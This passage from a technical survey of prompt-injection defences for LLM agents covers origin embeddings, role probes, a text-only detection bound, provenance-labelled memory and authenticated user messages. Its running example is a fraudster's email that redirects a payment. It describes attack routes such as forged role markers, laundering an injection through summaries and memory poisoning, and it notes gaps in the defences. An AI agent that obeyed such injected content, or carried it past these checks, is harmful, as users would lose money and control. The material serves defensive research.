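AgentDyn is a benchmark in which third-party text can contain both attacks and instructions the agent needs. RAISED preserved Gemma's ability to use those instructions, while SecAlign++ completed about a quarter fewer tasks. SecAlign++'s training run was much shorter here than in its original recipe, and its training data contained no tool calls. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the low attack success rates may be as fragile as Gemini 2.5's 18%. The figures also don't measure forged turns separately, and resistance to other injections often doesn't carry over to them, as Edelman and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B.

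### Origin labels attached to each token

Another approach gives the model source information that isn't text. Zhang and colleagues modified the transformer so that every token comes with a number for its origin: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the assistant's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted external content. The application assigns these numbers before the model processes the tokens. This approach brings a platform-held label inside the model and resembles the separate channel that telephone companies adopted.

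The number affects the model in two places. First, the model adds an *origin embedding*, a learned vector for each origin, to the vector of each token:

$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\, E_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $r_i$ is its origin and $\alpha$ is a learned weight. Second, a learned table $B$ changes how much attention a token at position $i$ pays to an earlier token at position $j$:

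$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first term is the usual attention score, which depends on content. Before the final training stage, Zhang and colleagues set $B$ to a large negative value $-\delta$ wherever an assistant or user token attends to an untrusted one, and to zero elsewhere. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{a_{ij}}$, so this multiplies the weight on untrusted text by $e^{-\delta}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If $\delta$ were 5, the factor would be about 0.007.

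Attacks on the modified Llama-3-8B succeeded 0.7% of the time on a test set like its training data and at most 0.03% of the time on three others. The same fine-tuning without the new components gave rates of 0.8% on the first set and between 0.3% and 8.6% on the others. When the researchers set the attention table $B$ to zero after training, the rates rose to between 68% and 90%, so the table provides nearly all the protection.

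They also tested two adaptive attacks with full access to the model's weights. One attack's success rate fell from 50.7% on the original model to 1.4% on the modified one, and the other's fell from about 48% to below 2%. These results are stronger evidence than a fixed test would provide. The design helps explain the drop, because an attacker can change the words in an email but not its origin number. An imitation marker would therefore have the same number as the rest of the email.

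However, Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate result for forged role markers. Edelman and colleagues found the same gap in the papers on four earlier designs, including role embeddings on every token and separate input streams for each role. The papers all reported better resistance to injection, but none tested forged special tokens.

A more serious limitation is that the origin numbers in the training data relied on information that real software lacks. Zhang and colleagues inserted each attack into a document, then gave the document the number 2 (trusted) and the attack the number 3 (untrusted). An application can label a supplier's email as an email, but it can't identify which sentences a fraudster wrote. If the whole email gets number 3, the model also suppresses the legitimate content, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The agent might then be unable to read an invoice in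 the email. Their test of general ability doesn't address this, because it used ordinary instructions and no untrusted documents.

Origin numbers also don't carry over automatically to rewritten text. When the agent writes a note about the email, the note's tokens get origin number 1 because they are assistant tokens. Later queries can freely attend to the account number in the note, although the same digits had origin number 3 in the email. Keeping the untrusted origin number would require software that tracks what the note was based on.

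### Comparing the model's reading with the server's record

Software can also look for forged turns by comparing the server's record of the speaker with the model's activations, rather than with its answers. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate from the activations whether each token belongs to a tool result. If the server recorded a message as a tool result but the probe classifies any token in it as "user" or "assistant", the software flags the message.

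The training conversations contained no attacks and no meaningful text. Each turn consisted of random tokens between the model's real markers, so content gave no clue to the role. This worked better than training on realistic text. The probe uses activations from every layer, and the software flags a tool result $m$ if

$$\max_{i \in m} s_i > \tau$$

where $s_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$ not belonging to a tool result and $\tau$ is a threshold. Taking the maximum means that an attacker can't hide a forged turn by surrounding it with harmless text, which would lower an average.

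Edelman and colleagues tested the probes on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. The attacks ranged from imitations of a user's style alone to full forgeries with markers. The researchers kept only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. On both models, the probes detected more than 99% of these attacks with no false positives among 2,156 clean runs. At false positive rates below 1%, the probes outperformed classifiers trained directly on injections and the best of more than a hundred probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues.

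Zero false positives in 2,156 runs is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.14%, if the runs were independent. At that rate, an agent service with 100,000 such runs a day could have up to 140 false positives a day, and unusual documents might cause more.

The probes also caught the injections that had defeated self-labelling by telling the models how to answer. With a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the probes flagged all 1,000 of these conversations on each model and none of the 1,000 clean ones. Changing what a model reports about a source evidently doesn't change the activations the probe reads. But the attacker in this test was trying to change the model's answer, and Edelman and colleagues did not search for text that evades the probe. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model through its vendor's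 service can't add one.

Even a perfect role probe would miss any attack that doesn't change who appears to be speaking. If the supplier's email contains a forged "verified" label, the model may correctly attribute the label to the email and still treat it as true. The probe's result then matches the server's, so the software flags nothing. The probe would also miss an email that simply persuades the agent to act.

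The server's record may no longer identify the original source of a laundered note. When the agent condenses the email into a note, the server correctly records that the assistant wrote the note. Claude Code and Codex insert the summary as a user message after compaction, so a probe that classifies the fraudster's account number as the user's own words would match the server's record.

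## What text alone cannot show, and labels kept outside it

Once the agent has condensed the supplier's email into a note, anything that checks the note can use only the note's wording. A more capable model may read that wording more carefully, but Fei and colleagues proved a limit that no checker relying on the wording alone can exceed.

### The text-only bound

The proof covers any *text-only* checker, meaning one whose only evidence of who wrote what is the text itself. The checker may be a single program or a chain of models, such as one that summarises a session and another that uses the summary to decide which actions to allow.

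Let $t$ be everything the checker reads, including a record, such as the supplier's email, that contains a value such as an account number. $P_L$ is the probability distribution of $t$ when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ is the distribution when an attacker wrote it. The checker allows a payment to the account in the record with probability $p_L$ when the source is legitimate and $p_A$ when it is an attacker.

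The *total variation distance* measures how different the two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set $S$ of possible texts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A) = \max_S |P_L(S) - P_A(S)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. The theorem is

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Suppose 95% of genuine supplier emails quote an order number, 85% of forged ones do, and the emails are otherwise indistinguishable. The distance is then 0.10. A checker that accepts 95% of genuine emails must accept at least 85% of forged ones, and it achieves that minimum by accepting only emails with an order number. A checker that accepts only half of the forged emails must reject about 44% of the genuine ones.

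The proof is short. Let $g(t)$ be the probability that the checker allows the payment after reading $t$. Because the checker sees only $t$, $g(t)$ is the same whoever wrote the record, and

$$p_L - p_A = \sum_t g(t)\,[P_L(t) - P_A(t)]$$

Since $g(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $g(t)$ is 1 wherever $P_L(t)$ exceeds $P_A(t)$ and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so a checker that uses this $g$ reaches the bound, although building it would require knowing both distributions.

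If an attacker exactly matches the format and typical values of genuine records, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the record, the distance is 0. The checker then accepts forged and genuine records at the same rate. A stronger model can't change this, because the proof holds for any function $g$ of the text. A checker could stop every forgery by refusing all new account numbers, but it would also refuse every genuine change of account.

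### How well the premises hold

The theorem applies to any checker that has no separate record of authorship. It limits the checker more tightly when attackers can imitate genuine records more closely.

An honest supplier may well announce new bank details, but has no reason to tell an AI assistant to ignore its user. A checker can therefore refuse all such injected commands with almost no harm to honest suppliers. This fits the earlier finding that newer models marked nearly every injected instruction in their summaries but few account numbers stated as plain data. However, the bound applies only to the best possible checker, and a real model may do much worse for other reasons.

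Forged data can also be imperfect. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had a language model score stored memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and blocked those that reached a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 reduced the success rate of 81 attacks from 55.6% to 25.9% and still allowed all 27 legitimate actions, so the judge did find some differences between the texts. But reducing the rate to 3.7% required a threshold of 5, which allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. An attacker who can try many wordings against such a judge can also reduce the remaining differences.

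An unpredictable marker around the user's messages can show who wrote them when the text alone can't, but only until a model rewrites the text and drops the marker. A summariser that reads only the text can't add information about its author, so rewriting can never increase the total variation distance between the distributions of user-written and injected text.

Even an intact marker can't distinguish a real supplier from a fraudster, since emails from both arrive through the same mailbox and get the same marker. Similarly, role labels distinguish the user from a tool, but not a genuine document from a forged one that the same tool returned.

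### A label that a summary cannot upgrade

Software can instead record where each piece of text came from and keep that record whenever the text is rewritten. Xu and colleagues built a memory system that does this with six levels of trust, which from lowest to highest are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The model writes the text of each memory, but only the platform can set its trust level.

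Their *non-amplification rule* limits every claim $q$ in a memory to the trust level of its least trusted source:

$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_{o \,\in\, \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o)$$

Here $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. The only exception is an approval the platform recorded for the same user, target, kind of action and scope.

Before the agent acts, a gate compares the trust level of the relevant memories with the risk of the action. External information is enough for a search, but opening a saved workflow requires user history. Payments, emails, deletions and password changes require a user's confirmation.

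In the supplier example, the email comes through the mailbox, so its account number gets the external level. The number keeps that level when the agent summarizes its notes, even if the summary omits the email or names the finance manager as the source. When the agent later tries to pay, the gate looks up the account number, finds only external support and blocks the payment. If the manager then confirms the account through the company's interface, the platform records the approval and the payment can go ahead. An approval for another supplier's account would not unblock this payment.

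The gate must also determine which memories an action relies on. It first looks for explicit memory identifiers in the tool call. If it finds none, it matches values such as account numbers and web addresses. If the match is unclear, it applies the lowest trust level among all retrieved memories.

With complete records, the gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the main tests, and every user-confirmed action succeeded. The largest of these tests used 3,680 web pages, with 1,824 attacks and 1,856 confirmed actions. In a smaller test on a local web server, an attack counted only if it changed something on the server, such as deleting a file. All 20 attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with the gate. When Xu and colleagues ran the gate on memories without source records, it stopped every attack, but no confirmed action succeeded either.

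These perfect scores mostly confirm that the gate follows its rule. Every attack lacked a recorded confirmation and every legitimate high-risk action had one, so any gate that read the records correctly would separate them. The tests don't measure how often ordinary software would record the right source.

### Authority fixed by origin

Louck argues that a label is useless as protection if rewriting the text can raise it. If $D(x)$ is the authority that a defence gives to memory $x$, the defence is *malleable* when some transformation $\tau$, carried out without genuine approval, gives

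$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

The transformation might be the agent's own paraphrase, a trusted tool that repeats untrusted text, or several untrusted items that seem to confirm one another. A defence is malleable if it judges a memory by its wording, or if it relies on a record of the memory's sources that a paraphrase can break.

Louck's system therefore fixes a memory's authority when it is written, according to its origin. Text from the user or a trusted tool can authorise an action, while the agent's own notes can inform an action but not authorise it. Untrusted text can do neither, and anything derived from it stays untrusted, so the agent's note about the supplier would have no more authority than the email. Under the per-token origin numbers described earlier, the same note would have counted as the assistant's own text.

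A value's authority can rise in only two ways. Either at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, confirm the value, or the user gives a new approval that is valid only once and for one exact action.

To test the design, Louck wrote a formal model of an agent's memory, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and had a program examine every state the model could reach. When the gate judged memories by wording or by a breakable record of derivation, the program found a route from untrusted text through a paraphrase to an action. It also found a violation when the system did not fix a memory's origin as the memory was written. With authority fixed by origin, none of the 3,270 reachable states was a violation. The extension to larger memories relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

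Louck also compared five approaches on eight models. The table gives percentages, and the last column covers legitimate actions that relied on an untrusted source without confirmation.

| Basis for allowing an action | Direct attack succeeded | Attack succeeded after laundering | Unconfirmed legitimate action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Wording of the memory | 0 | 68 | 100 |
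| Record of derivation | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Tracking within one session only | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five approaches allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. But Louck represented each rival approach by a simple fixed rule, so the rivals' failures follow largely from how those rules treat laundered text. The single-session rule, for instance, treats long-term memory as clean.

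A test with Mem0, the memory product that rewrites what it stores, is more informative because the labels had to survive real rewriting. Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time without the defence and in none of 96 trials with it. The agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both conditions.

### Inheritance through a whole plan

An untrusted email can affect a payment without supplying any of its details. Suppose an agent pays an invoice only if an email states that the goods have shipped. Even if the account number comes from a trusted register, a fraudster can trigger the payment by writing that email.

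In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that tracks this kind of influence. A model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program then follows the labels through every step. Each value has a confidentiality level $c$ and an integrity level $i$, which is how far the system trusts it. For levels that form a simple ranking, a result that depends on two values gets

$$(c, i) = (\max(c_1, c_2),\ \min(i_1, i_2))$$

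Each result takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest integrity (trust) level among its inputs. A summary of a low-integrity email has low integrity, and so does any step that runs only if the email meets some condition. The system stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later request retrieves the result. The planning model sees only a description of each stored result, not its contents.

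Strict inheritance reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, even with no attack present. Under that condition, the label checks lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version that spreads each task over several requests. Most of the loss came from plans that used untrusted tool output in an action requiring higher integrity, such as paying an invoice from the details in an email.

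The security benefit was hard to see because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks. The checks lowered attack success from 0.4% to 0.0% on the original tasks and from 0.3% to 0.2% on the multi-request version. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used barely tests delayed poisoning of memory, where inherited labels should matter most. Their system also has no way to raise a value's integrity after an explicit check, and they suggest adding one in future work. Xu and colleagues' system and Louck's system recover some of the lost usefulness by letting a user approve a specific action.

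### An authenticated record of the user's words

Fei and colleagues address a narrower problem. Defences such as Progent write a policy from the user's request, but after compaction they read a model's summary instead. The solution is to give the policy writer only the user's own messages, while the agent still reads the summary.

When a user's message arrives, trusted software gives it a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute:

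$$w_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{session},\, i,\, \text{origin},\, \text{text})$$

The number $i$ is the message's place among the session's authenticated messages. At compaction, the software copies these messages word for word and signs the complete ordered list. Before anyone writes a new policy, a gate verifies the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

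Each check stops a different attack. Without the tags, an attacker could add a forged message to the list. Without the signed order, they could replay an old request. Without the count, they could leave out a later message in which the manager cancels a payment. With all three checks, an attacker who tampers with the list can block the agent but can't change what the policy writer reads.

The policy writer could name the fraudster's account only by guessing it. For a policy of at most $\ell$ characters and an account number with $h$ bits of unpredictability, the chance is at most

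$$\ell^2\, 2^{-h}$$

With 1,000 characters and a random 16-digit account number, that is one in ten billion. But a policy can also permit a payment to the fraudster without naming the account, if it doesn't restrict the recipient.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The table gives the number of runs in each category.

| Policy written from | Agent reads | Policy names attacker | Policy permits attacker | Attack completed | User's task completed |
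|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as user message | 18 | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Authenticated messages | Summary as user message | 0 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Authenticated messages | Summary as tool result | 0 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Authenticated messages | User's messages only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 8 | 2 | 27 |

The gate's policies allowed the attacker as a recipient only when the user's request had left the recipient open. The one completed attack also succeeded without compaction, so compaction did not cause it. In the rent example, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the gate blocked all 34 attempts to pay the account in the attacker's notice.

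Cryptography isn't always necessary for this. Codex keeps the user's messages separate from summaries without any tags. Fei and colleagues wrote a filter that follows the same rule, and it gave the policy writer the same text as the gate in all 40 runs. The two differed only when the messages passed through a file that the agent could edit. The filter then accepted replayed messages and spliced-in records, while the gate admitted nothing from an attacker in 608 trials covering eight kinds of attack. If the agent can't write to the stored messages, the simpler filter may be enough.

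### Values the user leaves to a document

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the account given in the supplier's latest email. The request is authentic but contains no account number. Fei and colleagues proved that the text-only bound applies here too, because the tags cover the same words whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote the email.

The only way past the bound is to authenticate the document's source, for example with signed tool outputs. Fei and colleagues also make trust depend on the field. A bank's system might be trusted for an account holder's name, but not for the free-text reference that a payer typed in.

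Two independent confirmations, as Louck requires, protect against a single bad source. In tests on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations reduced that to zero. When two sources depended on the same organisation, the attacker also succeeded 67% of the time if the software counted them separately, but never if it counted them as one. A company may not have two independent sources for a new supplier's account, in which case the agent must ask a person.

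### Missing and incorrect labels

Platform-held labels are only as reliable as the software that records them. Xu and colleagues tested their gate on 726 cases, based on AgentDojo runs, in which the records contained faults.

| Fault in the records | Attacks succeeded | Confirmed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing from 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing from 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
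| Confirmation missing from 20% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Source changed to user history in 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation forged in 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risk of the action understated in 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

The gate treats missing information as untrusted, so omissions block legitimate work but don't help an attacker. Forged confirmations and understated risks each lead to an attack success rate close to 10%, as expected if nearly every corrupted record lets its attack through. Changing a source to user history had no effect here because these actions require confirmation, but it could matter for actions with a lower requirement.

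Legitimate actions can also fail when the records are complete. When Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories to each case and retrieved only ten memories, the agent completed 79.4% of confirmed actions, because the ten sometimes did not include the one containing the confirmation. Retrieving 20 memories raised the completion rate to 99.0%.

The model doesn't control the role field, but some software assigns the wrong source there by design. Version 1.26.0 of the agent framework smolagents puts tool results in the user role by default. Fei and colleagues combined it with Progent in 16 banking tasks. Every policy named the attacker's account, and the agent completed the attacker's action in 11 of the tasks. Claude Code also loads a project's instruction file as part of a user message, although the agent may have edited that file in an earlier session.

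A genuine label can also end up on the wrong value. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) consider a compromised agent that presents a validly signed "trusted" label from one harmless tool result to justify an unrelated, dangerous action. The signature is authentic, so a gate that checks only the signature allows the action. In their defence, the software between the agents and their tools keeps its own record of what each action depends on. In their test, the software used this record to block the action even when the agent left the untrusted source out of its request.

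### Tracing influence through a paraphrase

Inheritance works only if the software knows which sources influenced a result. The software can match an account number exactly, but a model may paraphrase a document, combine details from several, or choose a different tool because of something it read. Louck concedes that one supporting study identified influence by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

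The cautious option is to assume that everything in the model's context influenced every later action. Yocam and colleagues do this for text that tools extract from hidden or encoded content. Once such text enters an agent's context, the software blocks every critical action until someone clears the source through an audited procedure. The agent completed 100% of legitimate tasks with that procedure and 67% without it. If a company applied the same rule to all email, its supplier agent couldn't pay anyone without approval after reading a single message. The protection ends if one agent paraphrases the text to another through a channel that the software doesn't monitor.

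Estimating the influence is more selective but less certain. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyses an agent's log after the agent has run. It stores source labels with memories, so it can connect a document from one session to an action in another. It searches the action for exact or partial copies of the document, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way had the document contained nothing relevant.

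NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 on 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, half of them with real influence. A baseline that relied on known paths between tools scored 0.522. NeuroTaint's precision of 0.921 and recall of 0.935 correspond to about 16 false alarms and 13 missed cases. Its last step depends on a model's guess about what another model would have done, which is hard to verify from a log. Because the analysis runs afterwards, it could help a company trace a fraudulent payment to the supplier's email, but it could not stop the payment.
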